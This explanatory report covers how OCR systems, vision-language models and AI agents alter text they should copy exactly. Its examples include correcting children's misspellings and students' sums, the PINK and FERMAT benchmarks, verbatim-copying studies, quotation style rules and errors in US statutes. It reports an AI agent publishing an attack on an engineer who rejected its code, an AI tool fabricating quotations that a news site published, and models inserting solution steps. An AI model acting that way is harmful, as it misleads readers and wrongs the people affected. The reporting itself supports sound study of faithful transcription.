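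The old and new transcripts differed more for fifth-graders than for ninth-graders, and more for pupils at comprehensive schools than for those at academic ones. The normalized transcripts had therefore hidden more errors in the groups that made more of them.

The new transcription rules cover several cases that "copy exactly" doesn't settle. German nouns take a capital letter, and a child who isn't sure whether a word is a noun may write the capital and the small letter on top of each other. The transcriber records both letters in curly brackets. Each crossed-out character is replaced with a hash sign. If an unclear letter could be either of two, the transcriber chooses the one that fits the context and marks the choice with curly brackets. This gives the child the benefit of the doubt and may slightly lower the error count.

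Gold and colleagues then trained a recognizer on their transcripts. It estimates which characters are likely at each point along a line, and a second step turns those estimates into words. In that second step, the researchers could restrict the output to words in a dictionary. They tried several:

| Dictionary | CER | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 34.7% |
| Words from children's books | 11.3% | 29.6% |
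| Words from children's books, plus generated misspellings | 10.0% | 30.1% |
| Words from the old transcripts | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| Words from the old transcripts, plus generated misspellings | 9.9% | 29.0% |
| Both sets of words, plus generated misspellings | 9.0% | 25.9% |

The dictionary of words from children's books cut the WER by 5 points because children spell most words correctly, and the dictionary helped the recognizer read those. But the dictionary contains only correct spellings, so the recognizer can't output "komen" when a child misspells "kommen" ("to come"), however clearly the child wrote it. A school that chose this version for its lower WER would lose almost every misspelling.

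To recover the children's misspellings, the researchers generated likely ones from 57 kinds of error, such as "Walt" for "Wald" ("forest"), which sound the same. They left out random slips such as "Wad" because there are too many possibilities. Even so, the dictionary from children's books grew from about 45,000 forms to 14 million, and the word error rate (WER) with it rose slightly. With so many wrong forms to choose from, the recognizer could output a misspelling that the child never made.

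Combining everything brought the WER down to 25.9%, close to the 25.0% achieved with a dictionary made from the test pages. That still left about a quarter of the words wrong. Gold and colleagues don't report how many misspellings each version kept, so the scores don't show whether a teacher could rely on the transcripts for feedback.

A vision-language model has no fixed word list, so it can write any misspelling. It is still biased toward ordinary words. This bias is weaker than a dictionary's restrictions, but a school can't correct it by adding "komen" to a word list.

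### Mistakes in mathematics

A model can also correct a student's arithmetic while transcribing it. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini did this to a quiz answer in which the student wrote 3 + 2 = 6. When the researchers added "Do not correct any math or logical errors or typos" to the prompt, the model left the error in place across repeated runs. This is only one example, and a similar instruction reduced the damage in FaithC4 without eliminating it.

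Having a model grade straight from the image may not avoid the problem. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) describes VLMs answering questions about students' drawings. In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares, but the model counted 9, the number in another student's correct solution. After reviewing such errors by hand, the researchers suggested that models assume by default that a solution is correct.

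*OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) is a larger test of 13 systems on 77,572 images of handwriting. Guo and colleagues collected 31,396 of the images themselves, including 874 Chinese compositions and 30,522 pieces of mathematical work from more than 6,000 answer sheets. The reference transcripts for these images keep misspellings and miscopied numbers but leave out anything the student crossed out, so they suit a teacher who grades the final answer better than a researcher who studies how students revise. The remaining images come from public data and keep their existing transcripts.

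A model drafted the new reference transcripts, and experts checked them in two rounds. Some of the model's corrections to student errors may remain, since a reviewer can easily overlook a correct sum.

Guo and colleagues asked the systems to convert the text and formulas to Markdown, a simple text format, without mentioning errors. The best system overall, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a CER of 30.9%. On multi-line formulas, its CER rose from 25.0% for the easy set to 57.1% for the hard one. These figures would be lower on ordinary homework, because the researchers discarded public images that another Qwen model could read easily.

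The study gives examples of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B correcting students' mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. It lists inserted steps as another recurring fault, which could earn a student marks for working that isn't on the page. Guo and colleagues also point to error rates above 100%, such as DeepSeek-OCR's 154.8% on single-line formulas, as a sign of unsupported output. But changing a 6 to a 5 substitutes just one character, so those high rates probably reflect runaway or repeated text rather than corrections.

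A direct measure would need a list of the mistakes in the source:

> repair rate = mistakes that the model replaced with the right form / all mistakes in the source

### Telling the student's mistakes from the model's

A transcription error can raise or lower a grade. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between disadvantaging students and giving them too much credit. A student may lose marks for correct work if the model drops a minus sign, and gains marks if it corrects a wrong sum. Only students who lose marks have a reason to complain, so a school will get a misleading picture of how its system fails from complaints.

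*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of university students' circuit analysis, prompts a model with rules for finding misreadings in a transcript. A misreading usually affects one line, while a student's mistake tends to carry into later lines. If a voltage is 4V in one line and 9V everywhere else, the 4 is probably a misreading. The prompt also treats a missing minus sign as a misreading if restoring it makes the calculation consistent.

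These rules can help someone decide which lines to check against the image, but correcting a transcript with them would be risky because students also make mistakes that affect only one line. If a student forgets a minus sign while copying out a line, then continues from the correct version, the missing sign will look like a misreading by the model. The rules are even less useful for finding places where the model has corrected a student's mistake. If the model corrects a sum in one line and the student's later lines still use the wrong total, the inconsistency will seem to be the student's. If the model corrects the later lines as well, the transcript will show no inconsistency.

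### The PINK score

*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that penalizes repairs and compares it with BLEU. BLEU is a common score that measures how many sequences of one to four tokens in the output also occur in the reference transcript.

BLEU barely registers a repair. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, including one wrong number, and a model corrects that number and copies everything else. The change affects 1 of the 100 single tokens, 2 of the 99 pairs, 3 of the 98 triples and 4 of the 97 sequences of four. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares that still match:

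> (99/100 × 97/99 × 95/98 × 93/97)^(1/4) = 97.4%

The transcript scores 97.4% even though it no longer contains the mistake the teacher needed to see. Another model could keep the mistake and score lower for writing the formulas in different but equivalent notation. *PA-CDM* (2026), a paper on scoring handwritten formulas, shows how such differences can lower an automatic score called TED. Replacing one fraction command with an equivalent one lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.86.

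PINK (Penalized INK-based score) uses a language model to grade the transcript against a rubric. Because the grading is based on meaning, it can accept equivalent notation. The score also includes a penalty for over-correction, which is when the transcribing model fixes a mistake in the original.

Seong and colleagues scored 15 VLMs with PINK, and the resulting ranking differed substantially from BLEU's. GPT-4o received heavy penalties for over-correction, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful. Gemini's result may not carry over to other material, since it inserted more obsolete letters than any other model in one of Levchenko's comparisons.

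When human experts compared the two scores, they preferred PINK in 55.0% of cases and BLEU in 39.5%. Among the cases where they preferred one of them, PINK therefore won 58%:

> 55.0 / (55.0 + 39.5) = 58.2%

That supports PINK over BLEU, but a school shouldn't treat a PINK score as equivalent to an expert's opinion.

The test material is FERMAT, a dataset for testing how well models find and correct errors. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. It contains 2,244 handwritten solutions to 609 problems, mostly from school mathematics. GPT-4o, not students, inserted the errors into correct solutions. The researchers checked them, and 43 people copied the results out by hand. In 340 of the solutions, the change is harmless, such as a renamed variable. The other 1,904 contain a real error.

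Planted errors are convenient because the researchers know what each one is. Real answer sheets are probably messier, with more crossings-out and abandoned attempts, so a model's repair rate on FERMAT may not match its rate on real students' work. FERMAT stores the correct solution as the "gold" answer for each image. A transcription test needs the version with the error as its reference, because a comparison with the gold answer would count a repaired error as correct.

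A language model used as the judge may also miss a mistake or treat a repair as a harmless difference, and the penalty applies only if the judge detects the repair. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the judge.

Before relying on a judge, researchers can take exact transcripts, repair one known mistake in each and count how many of the repairs the judge penalizes. They should also give it exact transcripts in different notation to see how often it wrongly penalizes them. For planted errors like FERMAT's, a program could first search each transcript for the wrong expression and leave only the unclear cases to the judge.

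### Learners' speech

Speech recognizers could correct learners' grammar too. If a learner says "he go" and the transcript has "he goes", a teacher will think the learner knows the -s ending. Heuser and colleagues found that dialect grammar was a source of disagreement between transcripts of African American English, so similar changes to learners' speech seem likely. Learners' accents and errors also vary from speaker to speaker, so rates for dialect speakers may not apply to learners.

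A recognizer can also create errors by missing an ending that the learner did pronounce, since a final "s" is short and easy to lose in a noisy recording. Take the earlier figures of 400 correct endings and 100 missing ones. If the recognizer adds 20 of the missing endings and fails to hear 5% of the correct ones, the transcript will contain

> 100 − 20 + (0.05 × 400) = 100 missing endings

The transcript contains the right number of errors, but the recognizer introduced 20 of them, and 20 that the learners made are missing. A linguist could still report the overall error frequency, while a teacher who gave feedback from the transcript would correct some learners for things they had said properly.

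Researchers studying spoken grammar should therefore choose the endings or words that matter to their study and have someone check those against the audio, even where the transcript looks correct. They also need to decide how to write mispronounced words. If a learner says "tink" for "think", the transcript can use the normal spelling and record the pronunciation in another layer. Writing "tink" in the main text would make a pronunciation error look like a spelling error, and a search for "think" would miss it.

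## Quoting sources and copying digital text

Web pages, emails and word-processor files already store text as characters, so an agent quoting them doesn't have to recognize letters in an image. A program can copy those characters exactly without interpreting them. But a language model normally quotes by generating the passage again, token by token, so it can still replace a word with a more probable one.

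### Two ways to copy a sentence

Suppose an invented news page contains this sentence:

> Katharin Voss told the council that the bridge was not safe for lorries.

The speaker's name is Katharine, and the page has lost the last letter. An agent that needs the sentence for a briefing can copy it in two ways:

| | Copying by generation | Copying by program |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the passage | The model decides which sentence it wants | The model decides which sentence it wants |
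| Copying the name | The model has "Katharin" in its input, but "Katherine" is much more common in ordinary text | The program copies eight characters |
| Copying the rest | The model could change any later word too | The program copies everything up to the end point |
| Most likely mistake | A changed word | The wrong start or end |

A model that writes "Katherine" gets both the page and the person wrong.

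In Python, the program needs three lines:

```python
start = page.index("Katharin Voss")
end = page.index("lorries.", start) + len("lorries.")
quote = page[start:end]
```

The agent still has to type the words that mark the start and the end. If it types "Katherine Voss", the search fails and the program stops with an error, which is much better than a wrong name in the briefing. The agent can avoid typing the name by having a program number the lines of the page and then requesting a line by its number, such as line 14. It should also check that its starting words occur only once, because `index` returns the first match.

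All this is wasted if the agent then retypes the copied sentence in its answer. Instead, the agent can put a placeholder such as {{QUOTE-1}} in its draft, and a program can replace it with the sentence once the draft is finished.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about research papers. Its system answers by selecting passages from the papers, so the model's main job is to choose the right ones. A small model trained for this job chose better than the much larger language models in the comparison. Such a system can't change the spelling in a passage, though it can still pick a misleading one.

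### How accurately models retype their input

Most current models can quote short, clean passages well. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions and support each claim with a quotation from a clinical guideline. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed a check against the source text, as did 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The check ignored differences in capitals and minor symbols, so a quotation could pass without being an exact copy.

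*VetScore* (2026) found a wider spread between models in answers to veterinary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly in 93% of cases, GPT-5.4's in 80% and Mistral Small 4's in 42%. Allowing for ellipses raised GPT-5.4's figure to 93%. Mistral Small 4 paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts and made up all or part of another 14%.

Longer passages are harder. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, blocks of code and random strings that looked like security keys. A single wrong character made an answer wrong, apart from some differences in spacing. These are the percentages of exact answers:

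| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied almost every random key but only 56% of the contract answers, so trouble copying characters can't be the main reason for its low contract score. The contract task also required the model to decide where each clause began and ended, and put the clauses into a JSON structure. Qwen3-8B improved from 16.3% to 96.5% after training on only 658 contract examples. It probably learned the expected boundaries and format, since it could already copy most passages from papers.

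Models also made mistakes in the middle of a passage. In one random key, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" and copied the characters around it correctly. Zhang, Gao and colleagues explain such errors with a margin:

> margin = model's score for the source's next token − its score for the best alternative

The two tokens are equally likely when the margin is 0, and the source's token is about seven times as likely when the margin is 2 (e² ≈ 7.4). Correctly copied tokens usually had large positive margins, while errors had margins clustered near zero. The margin at "IPv" was just below zero.

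The researchers built a plug-in, CopyGen, that proposes a stretch of the source, slightly adjusts the margin at each token and accepts the text up to the first token that fails. It raised three small models' average share of exact answers from 51.9% to 70.3%. A cruder rule, which kept copying from the longest match in the source, got 93% of the code right but none of the contracts, because it had no way of finding the right place to stop. An agent that copies by program fails in the same way if it chooses the wrong end point.

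Repetition causes a different kind of error. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy lists of numbers and strings made up of two symbols. Accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer inputs. They also repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The more repetitions they left intact, the less accurately the models copied the string.

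Wen and colleagues suspect that models copy by finding an earlier place where the surrounding text is similar and writing whatever came next there, rather than by keeping track of their position in the source. That works for random keys, where no stretch occurs twice, but it can send the model to the wrong place in a repetitive text. In an extreme example from *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 models had to copy 300 identical characters. One answer was too long, one was too short and one was empty. An agent copying a ledger, a list of similar names or a song with a refrain could plausibly skip or repeat a line for the same reason.

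Even a very low error rate adds up over a long text. According to *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026), training reduces a model's average error per token but doesn't guarantee that any long output will be perfect. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, its chance of copying n tokens without a mistake is

> 0.999ⁿ

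That is 95% for 50 tokens and 61% for 500. Real errors cluster in difficult places, so these figures are only a rough guide.

A model can also put words from elsewhere in its input into a quotation. In an example from *RA-MTR* (2025), Llama-3 had to extract a quotation from a George Herbert poem to accompany a passage. The passage contained "sweet dewdrops", and the model changed Herbert's "Sweet dews" to "Sweet dewdrops".

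None of these tests measured how often models correct misspellings in text they receive as text. Zhang, Gao and colleagues say they didn't test noisy documents or OCR errors. Tests with random keys don't measure this either, because a random key has no ordinary spelling for a model to substitute. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compared copying from text with copying from images. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6 all copied a set of telecom customer-service pages with 100% word accuracy from both. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the models keep deliberate misspellings.

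There is some reason to expect models to correct errors when they copy digital text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small models trained only on clean sequences could internally repair corrupted ones, so a model doesn't need training on typos to compensate for them. They tested whether models gave the right output despite damaged input, but didn't test whether models could copy the damage. A direct test would be to give models the altered pages from FaithC4, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, once as images and once as plain text, and count the restored words in each.

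### Documents that pass through many edits

An agent may also quote from a document that other agents have already edited. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* used reversible tasks to measure how much such editing damages documents. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A model that made no errors would recover the original ledger.

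The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, with 20 editing steps each. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a score of 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT-5.4 with 71.5%. Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

About 80% of the damage came from occasional steps in which a document lost at least 10 points at once, so a document that has survived several edits may still be badly damaged by the next.

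These scores measure meaning, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. The test therefore can't show how many spellings the models changed, and a copy that was meant to be exact could contain more changes than its score suggests.

Giving models tools to read and write files and run code didn't help. The four models tested this way scored an average of 6 points lower by the end than they did without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without. One reason is that the models still rewrote many files themselves instead of using code. GPT-5.4 used code for 45% of its edits, and GPT-4.1 for only 10%. The researchers had also excluded tasks that a short program could do, and their tool setup was basic. A short program can copy a known passage well, so these results aren't evidence against copying by program. They do suggest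 that an agent may need an explicit instruction to use its tools that way. The agent should also take its quotations from the original file, not from the latest edited version.

### What a quoter may change

Style guides let writers make some changes to a quotation without telling the reader, but they disagree about spelling errors.

*The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many US book publishers follow, is relatively permissive about changes to quoted text. According to *Section 13.7 in the Spotlight* (2015), on the manual's blog, CMOS Shop Talk, a writer may silently correct insignificant typos, tidy dashes and quotation marks, and leave out irrelevant note numbers. The writer should use [sic] only when the error matters to the discussion.

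This permission doesn't extend to modernizing. The Chicago Manual of Style tells a reader to distinguish intended from unintended spellings, and not to change a document's character by updating old ones. For historical letters, The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* says scholarly publications must acknowledge corrections in brackets or notes, though it allows silent correction of some minor errors. Both answers follow the 17th edition. The 18th is now current, so a writer who has to follow Chicago exactly should check its wording.

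The American Psychological Association (APA), whose style is common in the social sciences, allows fewer silent changes. As Royal Roads University summarizes the rules, a writer may change the case of the first letter, adjust the punctuation at the end and switch between single and double quotation marks, but must mark any other change. Tilburg University's *allowed changes* adds that the writer may put an italic, bracketed [*sic*] directly after an error and use an ellipsis to show an omission.

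Other guides tell writers to keep errors. A Macmillan college handbook instructs students to copy the source exactly, including misspellings, and to put [sic] after each error. GrammarBook's *Using sic in 2024* says journalists should leave quotations as the person wrote or spoke them. An agent therefore needs to know which guide applies before it changes anything.

A name that looks misspelled is a poor candidate for silent correction under any of these guides. "Katharin" could be an error for "Katharine", "Katherine" or "Kathrin", or it could be correct. The agent would have to check another source, and a reader who can see the original spelling may be able to help.

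### Objections to [sic]

[Sic] shows that the quoter didn't make the error, but it can embarrass the person quoted. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Manuscript Preparation, Copyediting, and Proofreading* warns that people outside universities may find it impolite, and advises against using it to point out a harmless typo. The manual quotes the critic Louis Menand, who called [sic] a "damning interpolation" that combines contempt with condescension. This matters most when the writer is a child, a language learner or a customer with a complaint, because the mark draws attention to their spelling and away from what they said.

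Zwicky (2015), in *The perils of [sic]*, points out that [sic] doesn't identify the error or give the correct text, so readers have to work these out and may get them wrong. Writers also put it after words that are acceptable. Macmillan's *Using brackets to make quotations clear (APA)* tells students to be very certain that there is an error and to know the correct form before adding [sic], a standard that editors of old manuscripts can't always meet.

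There are several alternatives:

| Treatment | The invented sentence |
|---|---|
| [sic] | Katharin [sic] Voss told the council that the bridge was not safe for lorries. |
| Correction in brackets | Katharin[e] Voss told the council that the bridge was not safe for lorries. |
| One general note | The exact sentence, with a note that all quotations keep the spelling of their sources |
| Paraphrase | Katharine Voss warned the council that lorries could not use the bridge safely. |

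Chicago considers a bracketed correction somewhat less aggressive than [sic]. The correction also gives the reader the right name and still shows the source's spelling. A general note suits a text with many errors, such as a set of online comments. It is also the easiest option for an agent, because the agent doesn't have to decide whether each odd spelling is wrong. A paraphrase avoids the problem when readers don't need the exact words.

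### The Ars Technica retraction

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer. An AI agent had written a post attacking him after he rejected its code. The article included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog. In a statement reproduced by Techdirt, Shambaugh replied that he hadn't written them and that they had never existed.

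Ars Technica withdrew the article. The site's *Editor’s Note* (2026), dated February 15, confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The note called this a serious failure of the site's standards and a breach of its written policy, and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. The site later dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*.

OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, names ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that Edwards said he had been ill and had tried to use the experimental tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". He wanted exact quotations, but the published article contained sentences that no source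 had written.

A program could have caught this by searching Shambaugh's blog post for each quotation, because none of the invented ones would have matched. The search takes less than a second and doesn't depend on how carefully a person reads.

### A quoting procedure

An agent can combine copying by program with the style guide's rules in this order:

1. Save the source as it arrived, with its address and the date.
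2. Find the passage, and confirm that the starting words occur only once. Read a few sentences on either side to make sure that the passage is complete and that the right person is speaking.
3. Copy the passage by position, and keep the result as the exact version.
4. Compare the exact version with the source, character by character.
5. Make only the changes that the style guide permits, in a second version, and record each one.
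6. Insert the second version into the draft with a program.
7. When the draft is finished, extract every quotation from it and search for each one in the saved source.

The comparison in step 4 should always succeed if a program did the copying, so a failure means the agent retyped the passage or used the wrong file. The search in step 7 guards against later changes, such as a proofreading agent correcting "Katharin" inside the quotation marks.

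### When an exact match fails

The final search will sometimes fail to find an accurate quotation, because computers can store the same visible text in different ways and a PDF may contain line breaks that the quotation doesn't need.

| Difference | Source | Quotation | What the check should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Curly | Straight | Treat them as the same |
| Spaces | A line break or double space | One ordinary space | Treat them as the same |
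| Accents | é as one character | e followed by a separate accent | Convert both to one form |
| Hyphen at a line end | inspec- / tion | inspection | Try the source without the hyphen |
| Spelling | Katharin | Katherine | Report a mismatch |

A check can allow for the first three differences by name and nothing else:

```python
import unicodedata

MARKS = str.maketrans({"‘": "'", "’": "'", "“": '"', "”": '"'})

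def loosen(text):
    text = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text).translate(MARKS)
    return " ".join(text.split())

if quote in page:
    result = "exact"
elif loosen(quote) in loosen(page):
    result = "formatting differs"
else:
    result = "no match"
```

NFC is a standard way to store accented letters in Unicode. The last line of `loosen` turns every run of spaces and line breaks into one space. The program uses the loosened text only for the comparison, never in the draft. "Katherine" still produces "no match" because the function doesn't change letters.

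Hyphens at line ends need separate treatment. If the program deleted them all, "inspec-tion" would become "inspection", but a "well-known" split after its hyphen would become "wellknown". The program should therefore try the source with and without the hyphen. A person has to settle the rare case in which both results are words, such as "re-sign" and "resign".

Some common shortcuts for comparing texts are too loose to check an exact copy. Ignoring capitals, as the medical test did, would hide a change from "Publick" to "publick". A stronger Unicode setting called NFKC turns a long s into an ordinary s, but it also turns 10² into 102. If the archive has decided to ignore the difference between a long s and an ordinary s, the program can treat only those two characters as equivalent.

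Similarity scores are riskier still. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that looks for earlier work similar to a research paper, accepts a quotation when its confidence score exceeds 0.6. That may be enough to find the right passage, but not to confirm that every word is correct. A copy of the invented sentence with "Katherine" still matches 12 of its 13 words, or 92%, and so does a copy that leaves out "not". No threshold can separate a harmless difference from a serious one if both affect a single word.

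Ellipses and brackets also prevent a direct match. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on false legal citations, tells the checker that an ellipsis only permits omitting words, so the remaining text must appear verbatim. A program can split the quotation at each ellipsis and search for the pieces in order. This check would still accept "the bridge was ... safe" as a quotation of "the bridge was not safe", so a person should read what every ellipsis replaced.

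The benchmark's instructions leave a word with a changed capital, such as "[W]here", out of the search. This avoids a false alarm but misses any misspelling in that word. Searching for both "Where" and "where" is safer. For "Katharin[e]", the program should delete the bracketed letter and search for "Katharin".

A quotation that matches the agent's saved copy of a source is accurate only if the copy is accurate. If a browsing tool gave the agent a summary of the page, a quotation can match the summary and still differ from the page. The text inside a scanned PDF usually comes from OCR, which may have misread the original, so the agent should compare any quotation from it with the page image.

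## Legal drafting and official texts

A statute's wording governs even where it is plainly wrong, because it is the only wording the legislature approved. In the United States, the House and the Senate have to pass identical text before the president signs it. A committee may have wanted something else, or a clerk may have typed the wrong word, but Congress voted only on the written text. A signed contract's wording governs for the same reason. An agent that corrects an error while quoting a law or a contract gives its reader words that nobody enacted or signed.

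Several people can correct such an error, each in a different way:

| Who | What they can correct | How readers find out |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature | Anything in the statute | It passes an amending act |
| A court | How the words apply to a case | The judges explain their reading, and the printed statute stays as it was |
| The parties | Anything in their own contract | They sign an amendment |
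| A publishing office | Small matters that its rules allow | It adds notes or publishes its editing rules |

The editors who publish US federal law can't correct even a spelling mistake. In Australia, the Legislation Act 2003 lets the First Parliamentary Counsel fix spelling and grammar in official compilations, as long as the law's effect stays the same.

Congress has passed laws to fix very small errors. When it enacted title 28 of the US Code in 1948, section 1449 contained the words "any attachment or sequestration of the", which made no sense there. The same words occur in section 1450, so somebody probably skipped ahead while copying. Congress removed the words from section 1449 in 1949.

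### Amending a misspelled word

Legislatures often amend a statute by quoting the words to remove and the words to put in their place. The quotation has to match the statute, errors included, or nobody can find the place. Suppose section 12(b) of an invented act reads:

> The licensee shall keep a seperate account for each client and send each client a separate statement every month.

The legislature now wants clients' money held in trust accounts, so the drafter writes:

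> Section 12(b) is amended by striking "seperate" and inserting "trust".

An agent formats the bill and corrects the quoted misspelling. That produces a different law:

| Instruction | Section 12(b) afterwards |
|---|---|
| Strike "seperate", insert "trust" | … keep a trust account for each client and send each client a separate statement … |
| Strike "separate", insert "trust" | … keep a seperate account for each client and send each client a trust statement … |

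The second instruction can be carried out, but it changes the wrong words, so clients never get their trust accounts. A longer quotation is safer. If the agent changes the drafter's "a seperate account" to "a separate account", the amendment fails because section 12(b) doesn't contain that phrase, and somebody will probably notice. If the bill's only purpose is to fix the spelling, the agent's correction leaves an instruction to strike "separate" and insert "separate".

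When an amendment from Congress doesn't fit the existing text, the US Code's editors record the problem in a note under the section. If they can't tell where the change belongs, they typically leave the text alone and explain that the words quoted in the amendment don't appear there. If the intended place is clear, they make the change and say they did so to reflect "the probable intent of Congress".

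Footnotes in the U.S. Code also record incomplete amendments. One in *Title 1* marks a place where Congress amended a section's heading but not the matching entry in the chapter's table of contents.

An agent can break an amending instruction even if it corrects no misspellings. The *Statutory Time-Periods Technical Amendments Act of 2009* lengthened many court deadlines. Of its nine changes to the bankruptcy title, five strike "5 days", three strike "five days" and one strikes "5-day", matching the wording of the section being amended. An agent that made the numbers consistent would leave some of the instructions striking words that don't appear in the section.

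### "So in original"

The US Code arranges the permanent federal laws by subject in 54 titles. According to the Office of the Law Revision Counsel's *Detailed Guide to the United States Code Content and Features*, the Code's editors print misspelled words and faulty punctuation exactly as Congress enacted them, and add a footnote where needed to show the probable error.

There is a real example in the *Class Action Fairness Act of 2005*. The Act refers to section 16(f)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 and gives its place in the Code as "15 U.S.C. 78p(f)(3)". That citation leads to a different law, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The U.S. Code's *Title 28* keeps the wrong citation in section 1453 and adds this footnote:

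> So in original. Probably should be "77p(f)(3)".

The Act repeats the wrong citation in a second place, where the drafters also left out the word "section" and wrote "under 16(f)(3)". The U.S. Code has a separate footnote there for each error. Congress has amended section 1453 twice since 2005 without correcting the citation. The copy that the Government Publishing Office digitally signed in February 2026 still has the wrong citation and its footnote.

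These footnotes are more useful than a bare [sic] because they show what the editors think the text should have been. But in plain text taken from the official PDF, the footnote mark becomes a stray "1" after the citation, and an agent has to recognize that it isn't part of the law.

Even with its misspellings intact, the Code doesn't always have the exact words of the act. Congress has enacted 27 of the titles as law in their own right, and those follow the enacted text exactly. In the others, the editors adapt some phrases to fit the Code, a practice that the Office of the Law Revision Counsel calls translation:

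| In the act | In the Code |
|---|---|
| this Act | this chapter |
| section 401 of the Social Security Act (42 U.S.C. 601) | section 601 of title 42 |
| 1 year after the date of enactment of this act | 1 year after October 28, 2009 |

An agent that copied "this chapter" exactly from the Code and presented it as the wording of the act would still misquote the act, and an amendment to strike "this chapter" from the act would fail. Congress took account of this in the 2009 law. It amended title 28 directly because it had enacted that title as law. But to change a rule on forfeiture in drug cases, which the Code places in title 21, it amended section 413(e)(2) of the Controlled Substances Act and gave the Code citation only in parentheses.

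### The deadline that read "less"

The 2005 Act contained a more serious error. It lets defendants move many large class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a group, from state courts to federal ones. The federal trial judge may then be asked to send the case back. Whichever side loses that argument can ask a court of appeals to review the decision, provided that it applies

> not less than 7 days after entry of the order

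The Ninth Circuit (2005) observed in *Bush v. Cheaptickets* that, under those words, an appeal in the first week would be too early and there was apparently no last day to file. Congress almost certainly meant "not more than 7 days". Appeal deadlines normally set the last day for filing, and the statute's next paragraph gives the court of appeals only 60 days to decide, unless it extends the period. That limit would make little sense if the parties could wait as long as they liked to appeal.

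In 2005, the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit called the word "less" in a federal statute a typographical error and read it as "more". The Ninth Circuit adopted the same reading in January 2006, in a case about meal and rest breaks at a transit company, and held that a party must apply within seven court days. The employees had filed the wrong kind of document in time, but filed the right one only after 43 days. The three judges admitted that it troubled them to replace a word passed by both houses of Congress with its opposite. They treated the employees' two documents together as one timely application, so the employees did not miss the deadline.

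The full Ninth Circuit then voted against rehearing *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Laidlaw Transit Services, Inc.* (2006), with six judges dissenting. Judge Bybee wrote for the six that the sentence was clear, grammatical and enforceable, so the court had nothing to interpret.

He also attacked the evidence of what Congress intended. The three judges had relied on a Senate committee report dated February 28, 2005, 18 days after the Senate passed the bill and 10 days after the president signed it, so no member of Congress could have read it before voting.

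Bybee listed other statutes in which Congress had written "not less than" without setting a final date, as evidence that it might have wanted a waiting period here too. This evidence is less convincing, because one of those statutes requires a report from the Secretary of State "not less than 180 days after October 28, 1991". It is odd to require a report no sooner than a certain date, so the drafters may have made the same mistake there.

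The three judges replied that they did presume Congress meant what it wrote. They thought Bybee was wrong to treat that presumption as one no other evidence could overcome.

Two years later, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2008), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc*, applied the text as written. Vertrue, a marketing company, had mailed its application on the seventh day, but it reached the court on the tenth. Even without counting the weekend, that was a day late if "less" meant "more", but Easterbrook accepted it. He noted that five other circuits had read "less" as "more", but none had rejected an application for being late. He agreed that courts should accept early applications, but saw no authority for rejecting one that was on time under the words Congress enacted.

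He also found a final date. Where a statute sets none, the federal appellate rules supply a limit of 30 days. Leaving weekends aside, these were the possible results:

| Day of filing | Words alone | "Less" read as "more" | Easterbrook's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Too early | On time | Accepted, and takes effect later |
| 7 | On time | On time | On time |
| 10 | On time | Late | On time |
| 43 | On time | Late | Late |

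Only the seventh day satisfies both "not less than 7" and "not more than 7", so Vertrue's lawyers aimed for it. As the bottom row shows, Bybee and Easterbrook both kept the word "less" but disagreed about its effect. Bybee considered the 43-day application timely, while Easterbrook's 30-day limit would have excluded it.

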